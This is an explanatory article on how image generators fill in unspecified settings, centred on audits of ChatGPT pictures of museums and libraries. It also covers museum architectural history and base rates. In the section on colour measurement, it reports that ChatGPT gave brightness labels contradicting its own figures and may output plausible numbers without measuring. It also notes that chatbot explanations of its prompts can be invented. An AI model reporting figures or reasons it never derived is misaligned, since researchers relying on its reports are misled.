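# Default settings and architectural stereotypes in AI-generated images

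## What an image generator adds when the prompt is silent

An image generator turns a written request, called a prompt, into a picture. Examples are the generator inside OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT and Google's Nano Banana. People make about 4 billion pictures a week with OpenAI's image tools alone, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). A prompt of only a few words describes very little of the finished picture, so the generator supplies the rest.

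The prompt "a curator in an art museum" specifies a job and a kind of place, but not the country, the year, the building, the source of the light or whether anyone else is in the room. An image generator still has to produce a room with some kind of ceiling and lighting, and either include visitors or leave them out. In *When Generative AI Goes to the Museum*, Spennemann and Robinson (2025) gave ChatGPT a longer version of this prompt fifty times and got mostly nineteenth-century halls, though they had not mentioned the nineteenth century.

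An underspecified prompt leaves open something that the picture must show. The setting is the place, building, period and props around the main subject. A default is the content a generator supplies most often when the prompt leaves it open. An architectural stereotype is a default in which a generator shows one kind of building so regularly for a type of place that the real variety disappears. A generator that always draws a lighthouse as a tower has a default but hardly a stereotype, because nearly all lighthouses are towers. Art museums vary more, occupying former palaces, old power stations and new concrete boxes, so a generator that always showed one of these would have a stereotype.

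Some of the literature uses "default" in a second sense. *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) uses "default images" for motifs that recur when a prompt contains words the model cannot interpret. This section is about prompts that use familiar words but leave out details.

### Why a picture has to settle what a sentence can leave open

Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran (2022), researchers at Google, give the fullest account of the problem in *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks*. They start by observing that descriptions and pictures both leave out information about a scene, but not the same information. The description "a curator in an art museum" fits thousands of rooms, while a photograph of a curator shows one particular room, with a floor made of a particular material. The table lists several of the gaps they describe alongside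 the museum request.

| What the sentence leaves out | Example from Hutchinson and colleagues | In "a curator in an art museum" |
|---|---|---|
| Details too ordinary to mention | The surface of a carpet, the source of the light | Floor, wall colour, daylight or lamps |
| The exact kind of object | Which toy a person has | Paintings, sculpture or video screens |
| Country and culture | The side the steering wheel is on when a man counts money in a car | Building tradition, dress, language of the labels |
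| Objects the event implies | The knife when a monkey cuts a cake | Picture frames, ropes, perhaps a bench |
| Style and viewpoint | Photograph, cartoon or woodcut; a high or low camera | A photograph of the whole hall, or of one wall |

The shorter the prompt, the more an image generator has to fill in. *Draw and Tell* (2026), a paper on training image models to describe their own pictures, points out that even a single object needs a setting, a style and a composition, so it includes a test on one-word and two-word prompts.

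To keep a picture vague where the prompt is vague, Hutchinson and colleagues suggest blurring whatever the text does not mention, drawing people as stick figures, or turning a figure away from the viewer so that the face need not be drawn in detail. They call this approach "Ambiguity In, Ambiguity Out". This works only in part, since a blurred hall still has a colour and a height, and a stick figure is itself a choice of style. Their alternative, which they expect to be easier in practice, is to return several pictures that differ in whatever the prompt left open, but somebody must then decide which range of possibilities the set should cover.

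The position paper also predicted that a generator would fall back on the correlations in its training data in the ordinary case, where it returns one sharp picture. It included a handful of sample images but no counts.

### How a generator makes a picture

The image model is the central part of the system and turns the final text into pixels. Its developers train it on a very large number of pictures, each paired with a text caption. Microsoft's *MAI-Image-2.6 / MAI-Image-2.6-Flash Model Card* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a model trains on images with detailed descriptions and learns to turn random noise into a picture that fits the text. Companies seldom publish the training pictures. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* lists only broad sources, such as public internet material, data from partners, and material from users and human trainers.

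In rough outline, the computer trains the model by mixing a picture with random noise, sometimes a little and sometimes so much that almost nothing of the picture remains. Given the noisy picture and its caption, the model predicts the change that would lead back towards the clean picture. The computer then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error. After a great many repetitions, the model has learned which shapes, colours and objects go with which words. If a picture captioned "art museum" shows a glass roof, training shifts the model towards associating glass roofs with those words, even though the caption never mentions one.

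To draw something new, the generator runs the process from the noisy end:

1. A text encoder turns the prompt into lists of numbers that the image model can use.
2. The computer produces a field of pure random noise. A number called the seed fixes which noise it is.
3. The image model removes some of the noise, in the direction that its training associates with the prompt.
4. It repeats this step until a clean picture remains.

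Every pixel in a generated image has a value, and there is no value for "not specified". When a generator starts from random noise, different noise leads to a different picture, so the same prompt can produce a marble hall one time and a white room the next. Some generators instead build a picture piece by piece, as a chatbot builds a sentence, but they also learn from pictures with text and usually make random draws.

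Many products pass the user's prompt through a chatbot, which may expand it before the image model receives it. This step is known as prompt rewriting. The rewriting instruction published with *Lens* (2026), a text-to-image model, permits "reasonable visual details" that make the image concrete. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a "thinking mode" that can also search the web while turning a basic prompt into a finished picture. The nineteenth-century hall may therefore be in the prompt before the image model starts work.

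### A default as the heaviest term in a sum

The idea of a default can be made exact. Write P(A | B) for the probability of A given B. Now list every setting a generator could put around the curator, in such a way that each possible picture belongs to exactly one of them. The probability of any particular picture is then a sum over the settings *s*:

P(picture | prompt) = Σₛ P(*s* | prompt) × P(picture | *s*, prompt)

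P(*s* | prompt) is the weight of a setting, the share of pictures in which it would appear if the generator ran on the same prompt indefinitely. The other factor is the probability of this exact picture given that setting. The default is the setting with the largest weight. The sum correctly describes the generator's output, though no component of the generator calculates it.

As an invented example, the weights for the curator might be 0.70 for a nineteenth-century hall, 0.20 for a white modern gallery, 0.07 for a converted factory and 0.03 for everything else. Fifty pictures would contain about 35 halls, 10 white galleries and 3 or 4 factories. Mentioning a white gallery in the prompt changes the weights, and if the model follows instructions well, nearly all of the total goes to white galleries. The weights also depend on technical choices such as guidance, a parameter that pushes a picture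 towards the prompt and reduces variety.

A setting could have the largest weight with only 0.30. *GRADE* (Rassin, Slobodkin and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter standard, applying the term "default behavior" only when one value of an attribute appears in at least 80% of the pictures. For example, 98% of the cookies in its pictures were round. The paper tested twelve image models on 100 everyday concepts, with six prompts for each. Some prompts were ordinary and others were odd, such as a cookie in a volcano crater, to see whether the usual shape would persist in an unusual place. Depending on the model, between 39% and 56% of the concept-and-attribute pairs met the 80% threshold.

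For the spread as a whole they use normalised entropy. With K possible values and weights *w*, it is

H = −Σ *w* log₂ *w* ÷ log₂ K

The result is 0 if every picture shows the same value and 1 if all values are equally common. The invented weights in the museum example give 0.62. The twelve models averaged 0.44 on single prompts, so their pictures were on average more repetitive than in that example.

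A weakness of this definition is that the default depends on how the settings are categorized. Splitting "nineteenth-century hall" into halls with red walls, halls with green walls, halls with glass roofs and so on may give the white gallery the largest single weight, even though no picture has changed. This is a good reason to fix the categories before counting.

A model can draw more than its defaults show. Teotia, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *DIMCIM*, separately measured what a model draws from a general prompt and what it can draw when the prompt names the detail. For a plain "table", all four models they tested heavily favoured wood, but they could produce glass tables on request. Some other requests failed, and the models still drew pillows on beds when the prompt said "without pillows".

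### Matching, exaggerated and false defaults

Whether a default misleads depends on the base rate, which is how common something really is. A default matches the base rate if the generator shows it about as often as it really occurs. It exaggerates if it is the most common option in reality but the generator shows it too often. It is false if another option is more common in reality.

When a prompt leaves out a detail, the generator's default can match reality, exaggerate it or contradict it. Most bananas people buy are yellow, so a generator that draws them yellow when the prompt names no colour is representing them fairly. All 350 curators in Spennemann and Robinson's pictures were white. In the United States, 82.6% of archivists, curators and museum technicians were white in 2022, so by that measure the pictures exaggerate a real majority. The male default contradicts the employment figures.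 Men made up 97.7% of the pictured curators, but women held 58.6% of those American jobs in 2022 and 72% of curator posts in Australia in 2021.

But Spennemann and Robinson also cite a British figure from 2018, when women were 49% of curators. By that figure men are a bare majority, so the same pictures are wildly exaggerated rather than false. The prompt did not name a country, so it is not obvious which country's figures should apply, and Spennemann and Robinson found no census data for India, China or Russia. Anyone who calls a default false ought to name the population they are comparing it with.

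Buildings are even harder to classify. The museum study does not report how many art museums occupy nineteenth-century halls, so its architectural default cannot yet go into any of the three classes. Anyone making that count would also have to choose between counting buildings, which would give a village gallery the same weight as the Louvre, and counting visits, which would favour the grand halls.

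An image generator can exaggerate a majority even if its estimates of the true shares are perfect. If it always drew the most common option, a 70% majority would become 100% of its pictures. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), a study of chatbots that ask questions before drawing, includes an instruction that comes close to requiring this. It says the chatbot must "fill in the most likely choice" where something visually important is missing. This is sensible for one picture, but a chatbot that followed it to the letter over a thousand pictures would leave out every less common option.

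### Audits, and why one picture proves little

Researchers can't see the weights from outside, so they estimate them with an audit, in which they send a fixed prompt to a generator many times, label each picture from a set list, and count the labels. Each run needs a fresh start, so Spennemann and Robinson deleted every chat before opening the next. They also asked for one picture at a time, because a chatbot asked for four at once tends to vary them. The wording matters too. Their prompt asked for a "typical" curator, which comes close to requesting the stock image.

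A single picture is weak evidence of a generator's default setting because it is only one random draw from the settings the generator might add. If the probability of a nineteenth-century hall were only 30%, three users in ten would still get one at the first attempt, and the most striking of their pictures would be the most likely to circulate. Three pictures with the same setting are also weak evidence, since a setting with a probability of 50% appears three times in a row one time in eight. Fifty pictures give a useful but rough estimate. If 25 of them show a hall, its true probability could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 64%. If all fifty do, the other settings together probably have a probability of less than about 6%.

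Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) faced the problem of small samples in *IMPLICIT-Bench*, a study of social stereotypes. They selected scenes in which the images from three seeds leaned towards a stereotype, then generated 300 of those scenes again with three new seeds. The same tendency appeared in 61.2% of them, compared with 8.7% of the scenes they had rejected. Most of the defaults were therefore real, but more than a third did not reappear.

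Comparisons between generators need even more care. In *DefaultShift*, Yin, Xu and colleagues (2026) simulated pairs of generators with identical weights and drew 64 labels from each. The uncorrected distance between the two sets of labels averaged about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a simple test on that distance wrongly reported a difference 98% of the time. *DefaultShift* corrects for this and accepts firm claims only from audits with 64 pictures per prompt and a stricter test.

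Labelling the images adds uncertainty that generating more of them would not remove. Dai and colleagues had two AI models label the same images from the model Qwen-Image. One found the stereotype in 52.5% of them and the other in 37.0%, mainly because the second more often labelled images as showing neither option. Both found the opposite of the stereotype in about one image in twenty or fewer, so the direction of the default is much more certain than its size.

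An audit result also applies only to the generator tested, at the time it was tested. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) reports that for bare prompts such as "a person" or "someone", Nano Banana mostly drew people who looked female, while OpenAI's GPT Image mostly drew people who looked male. Results can differ even between a model and its faster version. Yin and colleagues compared fourteen sped-up models with the slower ones they replace and found shifts in the colours of objects and, to a lesser degree, in backgrounds. No individual picture looked wrong, and the shifts appeared only when features were counted across many pictures.

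## Museums: nineteenth-century halls for art, modern rooms for science

The fifty art-museum pictures come from a larger audit, in which Spennemann and Robinson used ChatGPT to generate fifty pictures of curators in each of seven types of museum. ChatGPT mostly showed art, fashion, maritime and natural history museums as nineteenth-century halls, and always showed science and technology museums as modern rooms.

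### Seven museum types, fifty pictures each

For art museums, the researchers began their request with "Think about art museums and the curators working in these". They then asked for "a visualization that shows a typical curator", placed "against the background of the interior of the museum". For the other six museum types, they changed one word or phrase in the request.

The rewritten prompt went to the image model DALL-E. Spennemann (2025) studied the rewriting separately in *Who Is to Blame for the Bias in Visualizations, ChatGPT or DALL-E?*

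One person scored all the pictures, noting the exhibits, the showcases, the position of the windows and the apparent age of the building. A generated museum has no construction date, so the scorer inferred its age mainly from the ceiling ornament and secondarily from the window design. The published results use only two age categories, nineteenth century and twentieth century.

The table gives the results for the setting. Where the two columns on light total less than 100%, the remaining pictures had daylight from side windows.

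| Museum type | Nineteenth-century building | Daylight from above | Artificial light | Visitors in the background | Most common exhibits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 98% | 96% | 0% | 42% | Classical paintings and statues (96%) |
| Fashion | 84% | 70% | 24% | 0% | Mannequins (100%) |
| Maritime | 100% | 42% | 20% | 12% | Boats and seafaring objects (64%) |
| Natural history | 100% | 100% | 0% | 50% | Dinosaur skeletons (100%) |
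| Social history | 46% | 18% | 60% | 42% | Costumes, paintings and decorative objects (62%) |
| Science | 0% | 60% | 30% | 96% | A dinosaur skeleton with space exhibits (34%) |
| Technology | 0% | 20% | 80% | 98% | A robot, old cathode-ray monitors and newer screens (60%) |

Six of the seven museum types pass the 80% threshold that Rassin and colleagues set for a default, though the threshold is easier to reach with only two building ages to choose from. ChatGPT had no clear default for the seventh type, social history museums. Twenty-three of their fifty buildings were nineteenth-century, which is consistent with a true probability anywhere from about 32% to 61%. For art museums, the plausible range is 89% to almost 100%.

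Spennemann and Robinson write that most of the museums in their set look nineteenth-century (214 of 350), but that total depends on which types of museum they asked for. With three more types like science and technology, most of the pictures would have been modern, so the figures for each type are more useful than the total.

The older-looking halls have tall galleries, ornate walls and large skylights. Maritime museums have a lot of wood. Social history museums are smaller and more subdued, and most have lamps rather than daylight. Science and technology museums have clean lines and little ornament, but 60% of the science museums also have skylights, so a skylight alone doesn't distinguish the older-looking halls from the modern ones.

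The images of fashion museums show no visitors, while 97 of the 100 images of science and technology museums have people in the background. The request did not mention visitors in either case. In an article about museum attendance, the two sets of images would give different impressions of how busy the museums are, neither based on actual attendance.

The exhibits closely follow the type of museum, and some are narrower than real collections. Only one art museum in fifty shows modern art. A dinosaur skeleton appears in 86% of the science museum pictures. This matches Boston's Museum of Science, which displays a triceratops, but not London, where the dinosaurs are in the Natural History Museum, next door to the Science Museum. The technology museums combine robots with cathode-ray monitors, and a few add typewriters. Steam engines and looms fill many real technology museums but are not among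 the dominant exhibits in the pictures.

The people varied less than the buildings. Only eight were women, and all of them worked in art and fashion museums. Most of the men looked young and carried a clipboard or a tablet, and Spennemann and Robinson thought they resembled models in fashion advertising.

### Two famous buildings

The images of natural history museums strongly reminded Spennemann and Robinson of the main hall of the Natural History Museum in London, designed by Alfred Waterhouse and opened in 1881. The art museums, with their arched glass ceilings, reminded them of the grand galleries of the Louvre in Paris, and the fashion museums looked to them like smaller versions of the same galleries. They found the architectural details of the other museum types less consistent.

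These are the impressions of two informed viewers. The researchers did not measure how closely the generated halls resemble photographs of the real ones, or ask other people which building they saw. Still, the London comparison is plausible. All fifty generated museums have dinosaurs, and a cast of a diplodocus stood in the middle of Waterhouse's hall from 1979 until 2017, when the museum replaced it with the skeleton of a blue whale. If the images are based on that hall, they show it as it looked in several decades of photographs taken before the change.

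The Louvre comparison shows a weakness in the scoring. Henri IV's builders finished the long Grande Galerie in about 1610, and later architects gave it a new ceiling and its overhead light. An accurate picture of the gallery would count as nineteenth-century in this study because of the ceiling. Similarly, a plain renovation can make an old building count as modern. "Nineteenth century" in the table therefore means that the room looks ornate in a way the scorer associates with that century. The label is good enough for describing what a viewer sees, but it is a poor basis for comparison with construction dates.

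### Colours measured by ChatGPT itself

Spennemann and Robinson also wanted figures for brightness and colour. They uploaded the pictures to ChatGPT in batches of ten and told it to ignore the person in front. For brightness, it was to average a weighted sum over the pixels:

L = 0.2126 R + 0.7152 G + 0.0722 B

R, G and B are the red, green and blue values of a pixel, each from 0 to 255. Green has the largest weight because human eyes are most sensitive to it. The result ranges from 0 for black to 255 for white.

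The measure of colourfulness starts from two contrasts, red against green (rg = R − G) and yellow against blue (yb = ½(R + G) − B). With σ for the standard deviation of a contrast across the picture and μ for its mean, the formula is

M = √(σ²rg + σ²yb) + 0.3 √(μ²rg + μ²yb)

A grey picture scores 0, and the score rises when colours are stronger and differ more from one part of the picture to another. ChatGPT also had to describe each picture's lightness, temperature and main hue in words.

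| Museum type | Average brightness | Average colourfulness | Lightness in words | Temperature in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 46.9 | 68.9 | 100% medium-light | 62% neutral, 38% warm |
| Fashion | 105.6 | 117.0 | 100% medium-light | 98% warm, 2% cold |
| Maritime | 104.0 | 44.6 | 100% medium-light | 100% warm |
| Natural history | 92.7 | 41.4 | 94% medium-light, 6% dark | 100% warm |
| Social history | 86.1 | 53.9 | 80% medium-light, 20% dark | 100% warm |
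| Science | 74.6 | 86.0 | 100% medium-light | 60% neutral, 26% warm, 14% cold |
| Technology | 114.0 | 160.6 | 56% medium-dark, 44% medium-light | 56% cold, 44% warm |

ChatGPT's brightness labels contradict the measured values. Art museums are by far the darkest group, and even the brightest of them reached only 64.7 out of 255, yet ChatGPT called every one medium-light. Technology museums are the brightest group, but it called more than half of them medium-dark. A different scale would not resolve the contradiction, because the order is reversed. The average colourfulness of technology museums is also well above 130, which the researchers give as roughly the maximum for natural photographs.

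ChatGPT can run code on an uploaded picture, but it can also produce a plausible number without measuring anything, and Spennemann and Robinson do not report checking its results with ordinary image software. The calculations are simple, so such software could process all 350 pictures in minutes, and the researchers have archived them. Until someone repeats the measurement, it would be unwise to rely on this table for anything but the most obvious differences.

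In the technology museum pictures, futuristic devices glow in a translucent blue, azure or cyan. Spennemann and Robinson point out that other studies found the same glow when ChatGPT drew the future. ChatGPT's own labels give limited support, listing cyan-blue or green-cyan as the main hue in 56% of technology museums. Natural history and maritime museums were all warm in colour. When asked for a technology museum, ChatGPT seems to have drawn something closer to science fiction than to the historical machines that such a museum would mostly hold.

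### The wording, the scorer and some leftover figures

The word "typical" in the request is less of a problem for the buildings than for the people, because it describes the curator, while the setting is given only as the interior of "the museum". The word could still have made the whole picture more conventional. Generating fifty more images of art museums with "a curator" in place of "a typical curator" would show how much.

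Using a single scorer matters more for some museum types than for others. Spennemann and Robinson acknowledge that the scoring is subjective and argue that the principal author's long experience with generated images offsets this. But experience does not show whether a second person would agree. Most people probably would agree on the natural history museums, with their tall, ornate halls. In the social history museums, which the researchers place between the two extremes, scoring a few ceilings differently could turn 46% into a majority. A scorer who sees dinosaurs or robots also knows which type of museum is depicted, and may expect a certain kind of building.

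Some of the published figures belong to an earlier version of the paper. The abstract gives the share of women curators as 3.5%, but eight women out of 350 are 2.3%. The 3.5% figure matches eight out of 230, the number of pictures in the August 2025 version, *Draw me a curator* (Spennemann, 2025). The share of young curators is also out of date, since both abstracts give 79% but the detailed results for the 350 pictures work out at about 64%. The conclusion of the final paper still refers to 230 pictures. Evidently the researchers added 120 pictures during revision and did not update everything.

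The degrees of freedom reported for the statistical tests also don't match the number of pictures. Spennemann and Robinson tested whether pictures of the same museum type resemble one another more than pictures of different types, and they report 6 and 243 degrees of freedom. With seven types, the second number should be the number of pictures minus seven, which would be 343. A value of 243 implies 250 pictures, which fits neither version. This may be a misprint, and the differences between types are so large that a correct test would almost certainly find them too. The exhibits listed for technology museums and for maritime museums add up to 112% each, although each picture should fall under only one combination.

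These mistakes do not directly affect the main result. The shares for building age add up to 100% in every column, and all are even numbers, as they must be with fifty pictures per type. But the mistakes are a reason to trust the counts by type more than the summary figures that newspapers and other researchers are likely to quote.

### A new image model between March and September

A more serious doubt is that the pictures may not have all come from the same image generator. Spennemann and Robinson generated 230 of them on 9–11 March 2025 and the other 120 on 20–22 September. According to OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025), a new image generator began to replace DALL·E as the default in ChatGPT on 25 March, for both free and paying users.

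OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes DALL·E as a diffusion model, which makes an image by removing noise in steps, and the new generator as autoregressive, which makes an image piece by piece. The new generator was also part of the model that handled the conversation, so the chatbot no longer had to send a prompt to a separate program.

It is unclear which generator produced the September pictures. Users could still reach DALL-E through a special version of ChatGPT, and Spennemann and Robinson attribute all 350 pictures to DALL-E without mentioning that a newer model had replaced it. Spennemann knew of the replacement, however, and in *Prompt fidelity of ChatGPT4o / Dall-E3 text-to-image visualisations* (2025) dates it to March 2025 and warns that the 230 earlier curator pictures may not represent the newer model.

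The March and September batches contain different mixes of museums. All the pictures of art, fashion, natural history and social history museums date from March, while maritime, science and technology museums each have only ten pictures from March and forty from September. If the new generator produced more modern rooms for every type of museum, science museums would look more modern than art museums even if the word "science" had no effect.

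The building counts are one-sided enough to rule this out. If all fifty science museums look modern, then the ten from March must look modern as well. The same reasoning works for technology and maritime museums, so the published totals are enough to separate the two batches:

| Museum type | Nineteenth-century buildings, March 2025 | Nineteenth-century buildings, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Art | 49 of 50 | No pictures |
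| Fashion | 42 of 50 | No pictures |
| Natural history | 50 of 50 | No pictures |
| Social history | 23 of 50 | No pictures |
| Maritime | 10 of 10 | 40 of 40 |
| Science | 0 of 10 | 0 of 40 |
| Technology | 0 of 10 | 0 of 40 |

In March, before ChatGPT had the new generator, its images showed art museums as old and science museums as modern. In September, they showed maritime museums as old and science and technology museums as modern. The contrast between types of museum appears within each batch, so a change of model cannot be its cause. However, there is less March evidence for science and technology museums than the published total suggests. Ten modern rooms out of ten would be compatible with a nineteenth-century share of up to about 26%.

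Nineteenth-century buildings make up 76% of the March pictures and 33% of the September ones. The drop comes entirely from the choice of museums, since the share within each museum type did not change. Comparing the batches without separating the types would therefore lead to a false conclusion.

By the same check, the difference in crowds holds among the March pictures alone. Visitors appear in 48 of the 50 science museums, so at least eight of the ten drawn in March must have them, as must at least nine of the ten technology museums from that month. The four types drawn only in March have visitors in half their pictures or fewer. Colour can't be checked this way. Brightness varies far more among the science museums than among the art museums, which could mean that the two batches look different or could be another artefact of ChatGPT's measurements.

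OpenAI tested whether its new generator had weaker defaults for people, but it published no comparable figures for buildings or rooms. On prompts for a single person that left the details open, the share of white people fell from 90% with DALL·E 3 to 67% with the new generator, and the share of men fell from 86% to 79%. OpenAI also said it wants the model to reflect "a relevant range of possibilities" when it fills in missing details. It is also unclear from the museum pictures which generator was in use in September, because all 120 curators in that month's pictures are white men, a more lopsided result than either generator produced in OpenAI's tests.

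OpenAI has since released several more image models for ChatGPT, including Images 2.0 and 2.5. Spennemann and Robinson offer their pictures as a baseline for testing later versions, which is the right way to use them.

### How the skylit gallery came to mean "museum"

For more than a century, architects built art museums with tall halls lit by daylight from above, so that design is not an arbitrary choice.

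The first public collections mostly occupied existing buildings. The British Museum opened in a mansion in 1759, and the Louvre, a royal palace, opened as a museum in 1793. Architects then had to work out what a purpose-built museum should look like. Between 1802 and 1805, the French teacher Jean-Nicolas-Louis Durand published an ideal plan for a large square building with long galleries, rows of columns outside and a round domed hall in the middle.

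Two German museums of 1830 made classical museum designs famous. In Munich, Leo von Klenze gave the Glyptothek, a museum of ancient sculpture, the front of a Greek temple. Karl Friedrich Schinkel's museum in Berlin, now the Altes Museum, has a row of eighteen columns along its front and a domed hall behind them that recalls the Pantheon in Rome. Robert Smirke's columned front for the British Museum followed in the 1840s.

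The temple form suited the Greek and Roman sculpture at the core of many collections. Museums were also a new kind of public institution, often a former royal collection that now belonged to the nation, and the form gave them a dignity that people associated with religion and antiquity. It shaped the visit too, because people climbed steps, passed between columns and stood under a dome before they saw any exhibits. ArchDaily's *Forum, Depot, Maze* (2025), an opinion piece, still describes the traditional visit as a special occasion that begins with grand stairs or a threshold.

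Skylights had a more practical origin. Windows in the walls took up space that curators needed for paintings, and light from the side reflects off varnish and glass. Before electric lamps, a window in the roof solved both problems. John Soane's Dulwich Picture Gallery, which opened near London in 1817, is a row of plain rooms under glazed lanterns. Klenze's Alte Pinakothek in Munich, from 1836, put the large paintings in high rooms with skylights and the small ones in side rooms with ordinary windows. Other European museums copied this arrangement.

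Natural history museums needed tall halls to display whales and large skeletons. Cheap iron and glass let architects roof over a whole courtyard, as at Oxford's university museum in 1860. Holmes, in *Science and the Language of Natural History Museum Architecture*, dates these museums' great period from the 1850s to the 1930s and describes their styles as historicist, because architects borrowed from earlier ages to express scientific ideas. He adds that the same motif could have very different meanings in different places. Waterhouse, for instance, used a medieval Romanesque style in London and covered the building with terracotta animals. A viewer who associates round arches and a glass roof with the nineteenth century is therefore recognizing a style that imitated older buildings from the start and stayed in use for decades after 1900.

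Art museums kept to the nineteenth-century model well into the twentieth century. The National Gallery of Art in Washington opened in 1941 with a columned portico, a domed hall and skylit rooms, and its ceiling ornament could easily belong to a building a century older. By then the Museum of Modern Art in New York had moved into a building with a flat front, a street-level entrance and plain white rooms. White rooms have since become normal for modern art, but the temple is still the symbol for a museum, and many online maps use an icon of a small gable on columns.

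The generated pictures show interiors, so they contain no evidence about temple fronts. They do show the kind of nineteenth-century hall found behind those fronts. Such halls would be very common in photographs of well-known museums, so a model trained on those photographs would understandably default to them, although they do not represent museums in general.

### How old museums are

The museum study lacks a base rate. The best national count to use for one comes from the Mapping Museums project at Birkbeck, University of London, which tried to record every museum open in the United Kingdom since 1960.

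*Mapping Museums 1960–2020* (Candlin, Larkin and colleagues, 2020) reports 1,043 museums in 1960 and 3,289 in 2017. At least 2,246 of the museums open in 2017 (68%) must therefore have opened after 1960. The true share must be higher, because some of the older museums closed. The *Key Findings* page on the project's website lists 1,052 museums for 1960, which also gives 68%. The fastest growth came in the 1970s.

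The number of museums has continued to grow since 2000, but more slowly. The Museums Association's *Almost 530 museums have closed since 2000, study finds* (2025) cites the same research group's finding that 870 museums opened and 524 closed between 2000 and 2025. Museums are much more likely to close in their first ten years, so closures remove many of the newest, and the sector as a whole is ageing.

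A British museum is thus probably younger than many of its visitors. But its building may be older or newer than the museum itself. Candlin and colleagues deliberately included historic houses, windmills, watermills, lighthouses and old pumping stations, provided they had suitable displays. The Science and Industry Museum in Manchester moved in 1983 to the site of an 1830 railway station. The London Museum chose a Victorian market at Smithfield for its new home, a project that *The museum in lockdown* criticises for keeping the old idea of a museum as a central destination "defined by its architecture". The Acropolis Museum in Athens dates from the nineteenth century but has occupied its present glass and concrete building since 2009.

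The 68% figure therefore doesn't show how many museums have nineteenth-century rooms, but museum size is more helpful. Candlin and colleagues found that 56% of British museums receive fewer than 10,000 visits a year, and that at least 71.5% are independent of the state and the universities. Local history and transport museums are among the kinds that have multiplied. Some of these museums are in Victorian buildings, but a windmill or a village schoolroom from 1870 does not have a long gallery with a glass ceiling. Most British museums almost certainly do not have a grand hall.

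Large museums account for a much greater share of visits than of institutions. The British Museum alone receives about six million visits a year, as many as 600 museums at the upper limit of the "small" class combined. A user who asks for a museum and has in mind the last one they visited may well be thinking of a grand hall. In that case, a generator that draws one reflects the user's experience better than it reflects museums as a whole.

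Even without a complete count, the 98% share is at least exaggerated, because real art museums vary too much to match it. For the United Kingdom, the default is probably false by number of institutions, but uncertain by number of visits. The problem is worse for maritime museums, because ChatGPT generated no modern ones.

The modern default for science and technology errs the other way by leaving out old buildings. ChatGPT drew none in a hundred attempts, although it is ordinary for such museums to occupy them. The Musée des Arts et Métiers, the museum of technology in Paris, displays early aircraft in a medieval church, and Manchester's museum uses old warehouses. The default for natural history is probably the least misleading, at least for large museums, because so many of them date from the period that Holmes describes.

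All of the counts above are British, while the request to ChatGPT specified no country. A nineteenth-century hall would be a much stranger default for a country that built most of its museums after 1980. Even for Britain, the project recorded each museum's subject, size, location and opening year, but not when its building was constructed. The database covers more than 4,000 museums and is free to use. A researcher could draw a few hundred at random from each subject, look up when the buildings were constructed and note whether the main room has a skylight. This modest project would supply the missing base rate for at least one country.

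## Libraries: larger halls for universities and candlelit reading rooms

Two studies of AI-generated images of librarians also describe the libraries. Spennemann and Oddone (2025), in *What do librarians look like?*, had ChatGPT draw librarians in school, public and academic libraries. The school libraries were the smallest and the academic libraries the largest. Ito and Grimes (2026), in *Occupational identities in the age of generative AI*, collected pictures from three companies' generators and found many gothic interiors and candlelit reading rooms. Both studies focused on the librarians rather than the rooms, so there is less evidence on library buildings than on museum buildings.

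### School, public and academic libraries

Spennemann later reused the pictures to study prompt rewriting, and quotes a request with the same wording as the museum one, except that it asks for a librarian in a named type of library. Spennemann and Oddone also wanted scenes with either two librarians or a librarian advising a user.

The sample size is unclear. Spennemann combined the pictures of librarians with 230 pictures of curators and gives the total as 770 in one place, 640 in another and 680 in the results. Subtracting the curators leaves 540, 410 or 450 pictures of librarians. If the three types of library had roughly equal shares, even the lowest figure gives more than 130 pictures of each, which is plenty for a simple comparison.

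The catalogue record for the data is dated 12 March 2025, so all of these pictures predate the model change that complicates the museum results.

The researchers assessed people's position, posture, age and gender, along with the characteristics of the library. According to their abstract, which Price (2025) reprints in *Journal Article* for the library news site infoDOCKET, the buildings increased in size from school to academic libraries. The abstract also mentions a trend towards "older librarians" in public and academic settings, but no corresponding trend for the age or furnishing of the rooms.

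Viewers of an interior image have to infer the building's size from the ceiling height, the number of levels and how far the shelves extend. A wider camera angle can make the same room look larger, and a picture of only one corner would make even a very large library look small.

The direction of the trend is realistic. A school library is often a room or two inside a school, while a large university library can fill several floors. Public libraries vary most, from a shopfront branch to the ten levels of the Library of Birmingham. The default sizes may therefore be realistic on average but still miss most of the variety among public libraries. Testing this would require comparing the range of sizes in the images with the range among real libraries.

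In *How does ChatGPT generate image prompts that depict libraries?* (2025), Spennemann and Oddone also tried to find out why the pictured libraries looked as they did. They archived seven conversations with ChatGPT about what influences the prompts it writes. ChatGPT's explanations are weak evidence, because a chatbot can give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the picture. The rewritten prompts, which the researchers saved with the pictures, are much better evidence.

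*DEsignBench* (2023), a set of design tests for DALL-E 3, shows how much a longer prompt can contribute. Its expanded prompt for three teddy bears studying in the University of Washington's library describes wooden desks that reflect the library's "rich history", stained glass windows and a vintage globe. This is not purely a default, because the university's Suzzallo Library, which opened in 1926, has a gothic reading room with tall leaded windows and hanging globes. But the university also has a concrete undergraduate library from 1972, and the expanded prompt describes something much closer to the older building.

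### Ninety-four pictures and a "dark academia" look

Ito and Grimes collected 22 images from ChatGPT (which they label ChatGPT/DALL-E), 24 from Midjourney and 48 from Adobe Firefly. They wrote their prompts in American English and Brazilian Portuguese, kept each generator's standard settings, and deleted earlier conversations.

They used three prompts:

1. A plain request, "Can you create an image of a librarian?"
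2. A request to act as a book cover designer and draw a librarian for a book with "quintessential representations of librarians".
3. A follow-up question asking why the generator had represented the librarian in this way.

The plain request does not mention a library. A generator could answer it with a portrait against a blank wall, so the library in these pictures is itself a default. Spennemann and Oddone had asked for a library interior, so only the kind of interior was left to the generator.

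For the people, both researchers labelled every picture independently. They measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of agreements and pₑ is the share expected by chance. A value of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The values were 0.70 for race, 0.76 for gender and 1.00 for age.

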